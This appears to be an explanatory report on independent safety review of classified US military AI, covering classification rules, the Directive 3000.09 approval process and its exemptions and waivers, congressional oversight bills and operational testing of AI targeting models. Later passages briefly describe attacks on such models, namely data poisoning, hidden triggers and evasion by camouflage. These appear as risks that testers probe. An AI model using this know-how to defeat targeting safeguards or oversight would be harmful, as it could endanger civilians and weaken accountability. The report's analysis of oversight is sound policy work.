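# Independent Safety Review of Classified Military AI

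## How secrecy limits who can review a military AI system

Independent safety review of classified military AI means having secret AI systems checked by people who did not build them, do not depend on their success and can report what they find. In the United States, those who do part of this work include senior Pentagon officials, weapons testers, inspectors general, auditors who work for Congress and panels of scientists with security clearances. The systems range from drones that choose their own targets to software that ranks targets for an analyst. The Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, keeps even its inventories of these systems secret. Its unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects as of 2023, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a critical report from the Brennan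 Center for Justice, a law and policy institute.

Suppose a military command wants to find targets with a model that detects tanks and missile launchers in drone and satellite pictures. The model was trained on secret imagery, and someone asks an outside expert, such as a computer vision professor with no security clearance, whether it is safe. Models like this can fail. In a 2021 Air Force test that Toh and Ayoub describe, a target-recognition system correctly detected missile threats only 25 percent of the time because the test footage was shot from a different perspective than the training footage.

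The professor would need roughly five things to give a useful answer, and all of them could be secret. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still sets the basic rules for classified information. Officials may classify information on subjects including weapons systems, military plans and operations, intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, if they can describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security.

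- The training data, to see what the model has and has not learned from. Pictures from a spy satellite also reveal how good the satellite is, so the imagery would probably be secret even if nobody cared about the tanks in it.
- Test results, broken down by condition. An average hides too much. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone and satellite footage, recognized a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in falling snow. (Soldiers managed 84 percent.) A breakdown like that is also a list of vulnerabilities.
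- Access to the model itself, to try inputs that the developers did not think of. A model may retain traces of its training data. The Pentagon has discussed having AI companies train separate military versions of their models on classified data, as Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relates. Surveillance reports could then become embedded in the models, according to the MIT Technology Review article quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.
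- The operating conditions: where the military will use the model, from what height, against whom, and how long an operator will have to check each result. The Air Force's 2021 failure came from exactly this kind of mismatch. These details are part of military plans.
- Records of failures in use, including near misses and operators' complaints. Officials could classify these either as vulnerabilities or as information about operations.

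### Classification levels and clearances

Officials classify information as Confidential if they expect a leak to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Only officials with written authority may classify a fact for the first time. In the Pentagon, they record their decisions in a security classification guide, which everyone else working on the system uses to find the right marking. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) lists performance, vulnerabilities and weaknesses, and specifications among the things these officials should analyze, and a safety reviewer wants nearly the same information.

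Under the same manual, the official who approves the guide must either have program or supervisory responsibility for the information or be the senior security official in that part of the department. This makes sense because the person running a program usually knows best what an enemy could do with the details. But for the tank-finding model, the person deciding whether a bad test result is secret may well be the person whose program the result would embarrass. Officials must review their guides every five years, or sooner after a significant change, which is a slow default for software that developers may retrain several times a year.

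Anyone who summarizes classified material must also carry its marking over to the summary, so the professor's own report would be Secret if it repeated a Secret error rate. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. For example, the model's accuracy in fog, its accuracy at low angles and the region where a unit plans to use it might each be fit to publish, but together they could show an enemy when to move and from where.

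Agencies also may not freely publish controlled unclassified information (CUI), which falls below the three classification levels. An unclassified test report can therefore be kept from the public, and how much the Pentagon's testing office may publish is disputed.

According to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the order, a person can read classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (the clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The need to know is probably the hardest for an outside reviewer to get. It ties access to a particular official task, and whoever holds the information judges whether the person asking has such a task, so someone inside the government has to want the review first. A scientist with a Top Secret clearance for work on satellites has no right to see test results for the tank-finding model.

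Even then, the reviewer must read and discuss the most sensitive intelligence in the accredited rooms where the government keeps it, called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), without their usual phone, laptop and colleagues. Restrictions now extend to AI tools as well. In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system across the government, reminded agencies that their staff may not put classified information or controlled unclassified information (CUI) into AI systems connected to the internet or to other environments without the right accreditation (ISOO, 2026). A researcher who would normally use a commercial model to search thousands of test logs must find an accredited one or read the logs by hand.

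### Special access programs and Congress

For some programs, an ordinary clearance is not enough. Only people on a restricted list may know about a special access program, and sometimes even its existence is secret. If the tank-finding model belonged to such a program, the professor and most of the government's own AI specialists might never learn that there was anything to review.

Under section 119 of Title 10 of the United States Code, the Pentagon may not start a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. These are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in each chamber, along with the Appropriations subcommittees on defense. The section also requires the secretary of defense to send them a yearly report that briefly describes each program, its milestones and its costs, and justifies each new program. However, an editorial note in the code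 lists December 31, 2021 as the end date for the yearly reporting requirement.

The secretary may leave information out of the reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give the missing information to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, which, counting the subcommittees, means at most twelve of the 535 members of Congress. The items on the list cover money, schedule and justification, so the Pentagon could meet every duty in the section without telling any legislator how often a model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

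Legislators have trouble overseeing even the programs they know about. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, who argues that government secrecy and the opacity of AI together make a "double black box". Members of Congress may not know how much autonomy a weapon has or why it failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* argues that AI tools also shift power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers.

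Toh and Ayoub add a third box, company secrecy. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked vendors to fill in worksheets on topics such as how they prevent manipulation of a model and evaluate its performance. The unit's review a year later found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information, and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". A reviewer with every clearance might therefore still not get the five things on the professor's list, because the government may not have them.

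The White House has also done little to open classified AI systems to outside review. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security required agencies to keep inventories of their high-impact uses of AI, but it did not require them to send the inventories to Congress. President Trump has emphasized speed, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*.

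### What the secrecy protects

Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew that the Air Force's 2021 system failed on footage from an unfamiliar angle could try to approach from that direction. Fairly basic jamming defeated autonomous drones that American start-ups had sent to Ukraine. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI risk by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes subtler attacks, such as feeding a system false sensor data, corrupting its training data, or planting a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only under certain conditions. Knowing how a model fails helps with most of these attacks, so a careful safety reviewer's list of failures would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

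The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. But a 25 percent detection rate is both an embarrassment and a vulnerability, and an official can classify it in good faith because it is a vulnerability. People with authorized access may challenge a marking they think improper, and agencies must protect them from retribution. Outsiders can request a document's release, but they have to know or guess that it exists.

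The Pentagon's leaders are unhappy with how the classification rules work. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot program in October 2026 in which AI will help to manage classification. In his memo, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction": incorrect classifications, data trapped in separate systems, and delays in releasing important information that erode public trust. According to an Air Force notice from August, hundreds of officials classify information with old software, error rates are high, over-classification is frequent, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The pilot will use an Air Force system called ACME (Automated Classification Management Environment), starting on a small scale within six months. If it works,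 the department intends to make ACME the single authoritative reference for all original classification decisions. By late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) was reporting a rollout.

The memo is good evidence that the Pentagon keeps more secret than its own rules justify, since the complaint comes from the people who run the system. It is weaker evidence that outside reviewers will soon see more, because it is mostly about moving information faster inside the military, and better markings would not change the need to know or the access lists of special programs. The pilot also carries risks. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabeling but could also produce errors faster, and that an adversary might piece together secrets from many small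 releases. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it would use.

### Three kinds of system

The tank-finding model could be used in any of three kinds of system, and the Pentagon's review requirements depend on which. In an autonomous weapon, it might steer a drone that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. In a semi-autonomous weapon, it might guide a missile, but only to a target or group of targets that an operator had selected. These definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that they depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon that selects its own targets is still autonomous even if an operator watches it and can halt it.

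The model in a decision-support system only makes suggestions to a person and does not fire weapons. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts ask such a system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian damage for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft or other weapons already in place. The new plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius and includes a new damage estimate, which the commander and a military lawyer weigh against the chance that the target escapes.

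In this example, the system chooses which options a person sees before approving the strike, and that person may not have time to check them independently. This weakens the usual argument that decision support is safer because a person approves the strike. Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support systems, although they are already in operational use, including in Iran. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and which the software company Palantir builds.

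### Safety and independence

A military AI system can be unsafe in at least four ways. It can use force on people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack (an unintended engagement). It can behave unreliably, for example by working on the test range but failing in snow or under jamming. Its operators can lose control of it, so that they cannot stop an attack or no longer understand what they are approving. And it can do unlawful harm, even when it works as intended, if the attack breaks the law of war.

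The definition of an unintended engagement is in dispute. In 2012 the Pentagon defined it as a use of force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that were not the target. The 2023 version replaced "resulting in damage to" with "against". According to Toh and Ayoub, human rights experts argue that this change could let the military overlook incidental harm to civilians in a strike on an intended target. The department says it meant to clarify the definition, not narrow it. Either way, a safety reviewer has reason to count such harm.

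How independent a reviewer is depends on the answers to five questions.

- Who appoints and pays the reviewer? A professor on a program office's payroll may want the next contract.
- Who chooses the subject? A reviewer who may look only at the model's accuracy in daylight can do honest work and miss the main danger.
- What can the reviewer see? This covers the five things on the professor's list, and also whether the reviewer gets the originals or a briefing about them.
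- Who can stop the review? An official might cancel it outright, or withdraw access or money halfway through.
- Who may read the result? A report that goes only to the head of the program puts much less pressure on anyone than one that goes to Congress or the public.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for the Pentagon's AI policy, including its principles for safe and trustworthy AI. It kept the same duties when Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the stated purpose of the move was to carry out a White House directive to drive the adoption of AI. That purpose can conflict with the office's duty to say when a system is not ready.

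On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The new name follows a presidential order on terminology and does not refer to any new technology. Most documents about the office's work still use the old name. The office's website now names only two officials, and Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System when Vincent asked (*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

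## Approval by senior officials under Directive 3000.09

If the Army put the tank-finding model into a drone that chooses its own targets, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to approve the drone before formal development, and three would have to approve it again before troops used it. Directive 3000.09 has required this review since 2012, and the current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive sets up a procedure for approving lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit these weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

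The approving officials can see classified designs and can block a program. Hardly any outside reviewer can do either. But the procedure covers a narrow class of weapons, and the public knows almost nothing about how often the Pentagon has used it.

### Which weapons need the review

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons throughout the Department of Defense, from design to use in combat. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons.

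Four groups of covered weapons can skip the senior review, as long as the military intends to use them only in these ways:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.
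- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

"Operator-supervised" means that an operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Supervision alone does not exempt a weapon, so an offensive weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches still needs the review. The exemption for crewed ships and bases makes sense because a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. That argument is harder to make for defending a drone with nobody aboard. Materiel can also have people inside it, as a crewed aircraft does.

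The military service that owns a weapon first decides whether it is exempt from senior approval, although the service also has the most to lose if a review causes delay. Under the directive, services must submit the weapons that need approval, and acquisition rules must require them to document why a weapon is exempt. A Pentagon working group can advise on borderline cases, but only when a service or agency asks. The directive does not routinely require anyone outside the service to check a decision not to submit a weapon.

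### What the officials must verify

The officials conduct the first review before formal development, which starts at a decision point called Milestone B in major programs and after the preliminary design review in smaller ones. They conduct the second before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. Putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, but tests, exercises and experiments do not.

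| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
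| Time and place | The weapon will attack only within the intended limits, or else stop or get new input from the operator | No separate item |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess reliability under realistic conditions and show that developers can quickly correct unintended behavior |
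| Training and controls | No separate item | Operators have adequate training and understandable controls |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

Several of these items leave the officials a lot of discretion. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment can also be a broad decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without manual control of it. A commander who thinks carefully about a valley before releasing fifty self-targeting drones over it could plausibly meet the requirement.

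The standard for failures is similarly open-ended. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Considering the mission is reasonable, since a weapon that never fired would avoid unintended engagements but be useless. But the directive sets no numerical limit. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which may exist in other documents. Without a published threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether the officials would accept a weapon that attacks the wrong object one time in twenty.

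The directive also does not list the documents officials must read. Its text would allow an under secretary to study test results broken down by weather and terrain, or to read a ten-page summary from the program office. The difference matters a great deal for a model like the one that failed the Air Force's 2021 test.

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group helps the officials prepare. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the CDAO, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) and four parts of the Joint Staff. Including testers and lawyers makes the group more likely to notice a bad test plan. Every member must be a permanent federal employee or an active-duty service member, so a computer vision professor from outside government could not join even with every clearance.

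### A loitering munition in the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding which weapons need the review. Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition that carries the tank-finding model. This kind of drone circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. An operator tells it to destroy any tank of a particular type inside a ten-kilometer square, and the drone finds and attacks one on its own.

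A yes to any of the flowchart's four questions sends a weapon to the ordinary acquisition process.

- Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or will the military use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? The munition is new. The operator did choose a kind of tank, which sounds like selecting a target, but the directive's definitions exclude this. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is a general class and does not qualify.
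- Is it an operator-supervised defense for bases or platforms with people in them? No, since it goes out to hunt.
- Is it an operator-supervised defense for uncrewed vehicles? No.
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? No.

The munition therefore needs approval before development and again before fielding. If the officials refuse, the flowchart ends in an instruction not to develop or field it.

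The same drone, with the same warhead and model, needs no senior review if an operator selects the target. The munition sends video to the operator, the model draws boxes around what it identifies as tanks, and the operator taps one. This makes it a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's definition of that term expressly allows the software to find, identify and prioritize potential targets and show them to the operator, if the operator keeps the decision to select them. It sets no minimum time for that decision. If the model mistakes a bus for a tank and the operator has three seconds to look at a grainy picture, the munition may well hit the bus. The directive's rules on testing, controls and legal review still apply, but no senior official has to verify that anyone followed them.

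A small software change could make the review necessary again. If the munition can choose a target by itself when an enemy jams its radio link, it has an autonomous mode and needs approval, even if operators normally select every target. Commanders need the same approval to modify an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption, or to use it that way. Compliance probably depends on people inside the program noticing when an update makes approval necessary.

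In the final case, the same model is part of a decision-support system such as Maven. The software marks a tank on a map, an analyst nominates it as a target, a commander approves the strike and a crewed aircraft drops a bomb. The flowchart starts with a proposal to develop or field a weapon. Maven on its own is not a weapon, so the flowchart does not apply to it, and neither do the directive's testing rules and legal reviews. Those rules and reviews may cover the bomb if it has semi-autonomous guidance, but someone reviewing the bomb has no reason to examine the software that suggested the target.

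The directive does not require senior review when an operator selects each target, and none of it applies to software that is not part of a weapon. Neither limit depends on how often the model is wrong or how many targets it proposes. A decision-support system that proposes hundreds of targets a day could contribute to more wrongful strikes than a small stock of self-targeting munitions, though its human users have more chances to catch its errors.

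A weapon that already has approval needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those covered by the original approval. The directive does not define "substantially". Moving a munition from desert to snow should probably count, given how badly snow reportedly affected Maven's software. It is less clear whether retraining the model for a monthly update would count.

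### Waivers and legal reviews

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards.

A waiver can save lives when troops are dying for lack of a weapon and approval would take months. But developers working in a hurry have the least time to test, and an urgently needed weapon is likely to see heavy use soon after it arrives. The waiver covers only the senior review. Testing and legal review are still required, but senior officials no longer verify that those requirements have been met.

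The legal review applies much more widely than the senior review. The military departments must have lawyers examine every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to acquire or modify, including weapons exempt from senior review. Both versions of the loitering munition would need a legal review. The lawyers must address all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Traditionally, weapons lawyers consider whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate (meaning nobody can direct it at a military target) and whether a treaty bans it.

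Whether the self-targeting munition can discriminate between military and civilian objects is partly a technical question. A lawyer would need to learn from the testers how often the model confuses a bus with a missile launcher, and under what conditions. A lawyer who sees only the model's average accuracy could approve a weapon that is lawful to use in open desert but reckless to use near a town.

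The directive does not specify who may read the finished legal review. A review that includes classified test results would itself be classified, and agencies can often withhold their lawyers' advice from the public as privileged even when it contains nothing classified. Outside experts will therefore probably not see the review.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. The statement is not evidence that officials had found autonomous weapons safe, because they had reviewed none. The military may not have been developing weapons that needed approval, or designers may have kept an operator in charge of selecting targets to avoid the review. If designers did that, the directive affected weapon design even though no one used the review procedure.

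The department has disclosed less since then. In 2023 a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed such weapons.

The Replicator program should have been a good test of the senior review. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced the program in August 2023, seven months after approving the current directive. Its goal was to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The first weapon the Pentagon publicly named was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator selects the target, so it would probably be exempt from the review. The Pentagon kept other Replicator systems classified and does not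 appear to have disclosed whether any of them went through the review.

There is also no public count of how many drones in the 2026 programs the approving officials have reviewed, approved, rejected or exempted. The Pentagon has been buying small attack drones in large numbers. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a memo ordering the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. A manager with authority over so many drones could make it easier to find out which ones select their own targets.

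Outsiders can infer very little from the department's silence. It would look the same if the officials had reviewed nothing, if they had secretly approved five weapons after careful study, or if the services had labeled doubtful weapons semi-autonomous and never submitted them. The department gave the number in 2019, when it was zero, and later declined to discuss the subject. This is perhaps weak evidence that the number has risen, but the department may also have decided to say less in general. The Pentagon could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing yearly totals without naming any weapon, which would reveal very little to an enemy.

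### Are the approvers independent?

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive and is now at the Center for a New American Security, has described it as a way to scrutinize new uses of autonomy more closely before the military commits to them. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, argued in 2022 that many people, including some inside the Pentagon, mistook the directive for a ban. On this view, a clear procedure helps engineers as well as critics, because it shows engineers how to get a legitimate weapon approved.

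The approvers have different jobs, and all must agree. The under secretary for policy does not build or buy weapons and might refuse one that the research office supports. The officials are also senior enough that a program office cannot easily ignore them. A panel of outside scientists might understand the model better, but it could only recommend that the Pentagon stop.

Human Rights Watch has criticized the directive since 2012. It wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control over the use of force, and it considers the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" too weak. It has also objected to the waiver, and to the directive's limited scope. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so an agency such as the CIA could use autonomous weapons without following it. These objections are mostly to what the policy permits, so even an independent reviewer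 who applied the directive faithfully would approve weapons that Human Rights Watch wants governments to prohibit.

The revised 2023 definition of an unintended engagement still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond those consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A reviewer following the definition could not ignore a strike's excessive civilian casualties. Critics therefore have a weaker case when they object that the definition could let the military overlook harm to civilians, though it does exclude harm that the commander expected and the law allows.

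The review is only partly independent, judged by the five questions in the previous section. The approvers work outside the program and can presumably see whatever they ask for, including special access programs. But they all serve under the secretary of defense, who may have promised the president more drones by a certain date. Two of the under secretaries are responsible for developing and buying military technology, so their success depends partly on fielding it. The service decides which weapons to submit, the deputy secretary can waive the review, and the directive does not require anyone to publish the result.

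The senior review is therefore best understood as internal management control. It can catch problems that a program office has missed or hidden, and it makes named officials responsible for a decision. It is not independent in the sense used here, because the reviewers belong to the organization seeking the weapon.

### What Congress must be told

Congress has added some outside oversight through the annual defense authorization acts, which set Pentagon policy. The Congressional Research Service describes three reporting requirements. Since fiscal 2024, the secretary of defense has had to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The fiscal 2025 act requires a comprehensive annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers.

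The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, available in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, already requires the secretary to notify the committees in writing within 30 days after issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason and expected duration and describe the weapon or technology. The section also added legal reviews to what the annual report must cover, though it does not clearly entitle legislators to the reviews themselves.

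The notice requirement lets Congress find out if waivers become routine, but it has gaps. The notice comes after the decision, so troops could use a weapon for a month before any legislator hears of it. The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary may add a classified annex, which could contain the informative part. The law requires the secretary to send the notice to the committees but does not require anyone to publish it, so even the unclassified part may not become public.

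The larger gap concerns exemptions. A service's decision that a munition is semi-autonomous is not a waiver, and section 1061 does not require a notice of it. To check such decisions, legislators would have to know which weapons to ask about and then request the services' written justifications.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The senior review is still only Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June 2026 for a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill that would write the existing review process into law. The draft followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons. It would also urge the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it would set conditions on rapid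 adoption.

The text is more specific than the directive about human judgment. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, end its attacks and take manual control. The weapon would have to record its target selection data and logic, which would help reviewers find out why it attacked. The committee would also create a repository of incidents and have DOT&E ensure that covered systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds this year. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would essentially ban autonomous lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment. A commander's decision to release a self-targeting weapon might still count as such judgment.

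The committee's language largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June. The committee may have changed details, which could affect whether software like Maven is covered. The Coons-Reed bill would extend verification to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, so it might cover Maven. But its exceptions include autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could use that phrase to argue that Maven is still exempt.

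The Coons-Reed bill would also change who reviews systems. The under secretary for research and engineering would verify them at both stages, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding, and the under secretary for policy would no longer have to approve them. The bill would therefore replace three approvals with one, given by the official who also supervises the CDAO and its push to adopt AI. The review would be much less independent, even though it would have the force of law.

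Other parts of the bill are stricter than the directive. Each verification would expire after three years, and weapons that officials had exempted under the old process would need review. The Pentagon could field certain weapons without continuous human monitoring only if the secretary found them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, notified the defense committees and received no objection from any of them within 30 days. This would give each committee, a body outside the department, something close to a veto. A court might strike it down, because the Supreme Court struck down a one-house legislative veto in 1983.

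Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would more directly change which weapons need senior approval. With some exceptions, it would require approval for semi-autonomous weapons whose AI generates, prioritizes or recommends targets, probably including the operator-controlled loitering munition. The bill would keep the under secretary for policy among the officials who approve development. It would also define an unintended engagement in terms of the resulting damage, as the 2012 directive did in similar wording.

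None of this appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate failed to advance its committee's bill on July 14, by 50 votes to 46, and the House passed its own on July 22, by 216 to 212 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the defense spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the policy bill by its Senate number. Delay is normal, since these bills have become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year since fiscal 1977. Until a bill with these provisions becomes law, the Pentagon can weaken or abolish the senior review by rewriting its directive, as long as it tells the defense committees within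 30 days.

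## What operational testing can show about an AI system

Before the Pentagon's senior officials let troops use a weapon that selects its own targets, they must verify that tests have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions. Much of the evidence for this should come from operational tests, in which the kind of troops who will use a system try it under such conditions. A few dozen trials can show that an AI system is bad, but it takes hundreds or thousands to show that it rarely makes a dangerous mistake. Even then, the result applies only to the software version and conditions tested.

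### From the developer's test to the operational test

The loitering munition with the tank-finding model would go through at least three rounds of testing. First, the company that trains the model scores it on pictures the company has set aside. The second round is developmental testing, which the Defense Science Board (2024), a Pentagon advisory panel on science and technology, says is meant to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements. If the contract requires the model to recognize a certain tank from two kilometers away, engineers park that tank on a range, fly past at two kilometers and count how often the model finds it.

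In the operational test, a regular Army unit takes the munition on a mock mission. The opposing team hides its tanks under nets, jams the radio link and parks a bus nearby. The soldiers are tired and have had only the normal training. A munition could meet every requirement in its contract and still fail this test. The service's own test agency runs the test, and DOT&E must approve the plan for any program on its oversight list.

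The testers then try to answer three main questions:

- Operational effectiveness: can troops complete their mission with the system?
- Operational suitability: is it reliable, available and safe enough to use, and can troops learn to use it?
- Survivability: does it keep working when an enemy attacks it, including by hacking or jamming?

Systems of all kinds often fall short in testing. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged 4 of 11 systems fully effective, 3 of 13 suitable and 6 of 12 survivable (*FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026).

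The office now wants to greatly reduce, "if not eliminate", the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, so that evaluators can use data from every stage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has also recommended involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly. This makes sense for AI, because a model may change too often for a single test at the end to be enough. But the contractor chooses the conditions for its own trials, so an evaluation that relies heavily on data from those trials is less independent.

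### What the Pentagon's rules add for AI

Testers can read the rules a programmer writes for ordinary software, but they have to learn about a trained model mostly by trying it, because its behavior comes from patterns in its training data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), DOT&E's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, therefore adds to the normal requirements. It took effect in December 2024, and the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the department's rules, shows no changes to it since, although DOT&E plans to overhaul its manuals.

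The manual covers AI-enabled systems generally, not only weapons, and includes special access programs. It should therefore cover at least part of the Maven Smart System, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. However, it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. The exclusion applies to the large language models that the Pentagon has discussed having companies train on classified data.

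For the systems it does cover, the most important safeguard is probably a set of test data that the developers never see. Developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers so that both sides can score the model the same way. The testers withhold a fourth, the independent test dataset, which must not contain any example from the other three. It must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike the training data. For the tank-finding model, those unfamiliar examples could be pictures from a different season, a different camera and a valley absent from the training data.

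Program managers must also give the testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, which is most of what the computer vision professor wanted. But what testers actually get depends on what the contractor has agreed to hand over, so under the manual, testers advise on the contract terms.

Testers must also attack the model. They have to consider data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the training data, and evasion, in which an enemy fools the finished model. To test evasion, they might try different patterns of paint and netting on a tank until the model no longer recognizes it.

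The evaluation must also cover the people using the system. Testers measure users' workload, whether they can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. This is especially important for the version of the munition whose operator selects each target. Suppose the model mislabels 5 percent of vehicles. An operator who catches four out of five mistakes misses errors on 1 percent of vehicles, while an operator who has three seconds and catches only one in five misses errors on 4 percent, using the same model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warns that technical measures of a system may not reflect its performance in operations.

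After fielding, the program has to monitor for drift, meaning changes in the data the model receives. It must also decide in advance what will trigger new tests. Test plans must state when and how often developers retrain the model and which tests follow. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 separately requires tests of later changes to make sure critical safety features have not degraded.

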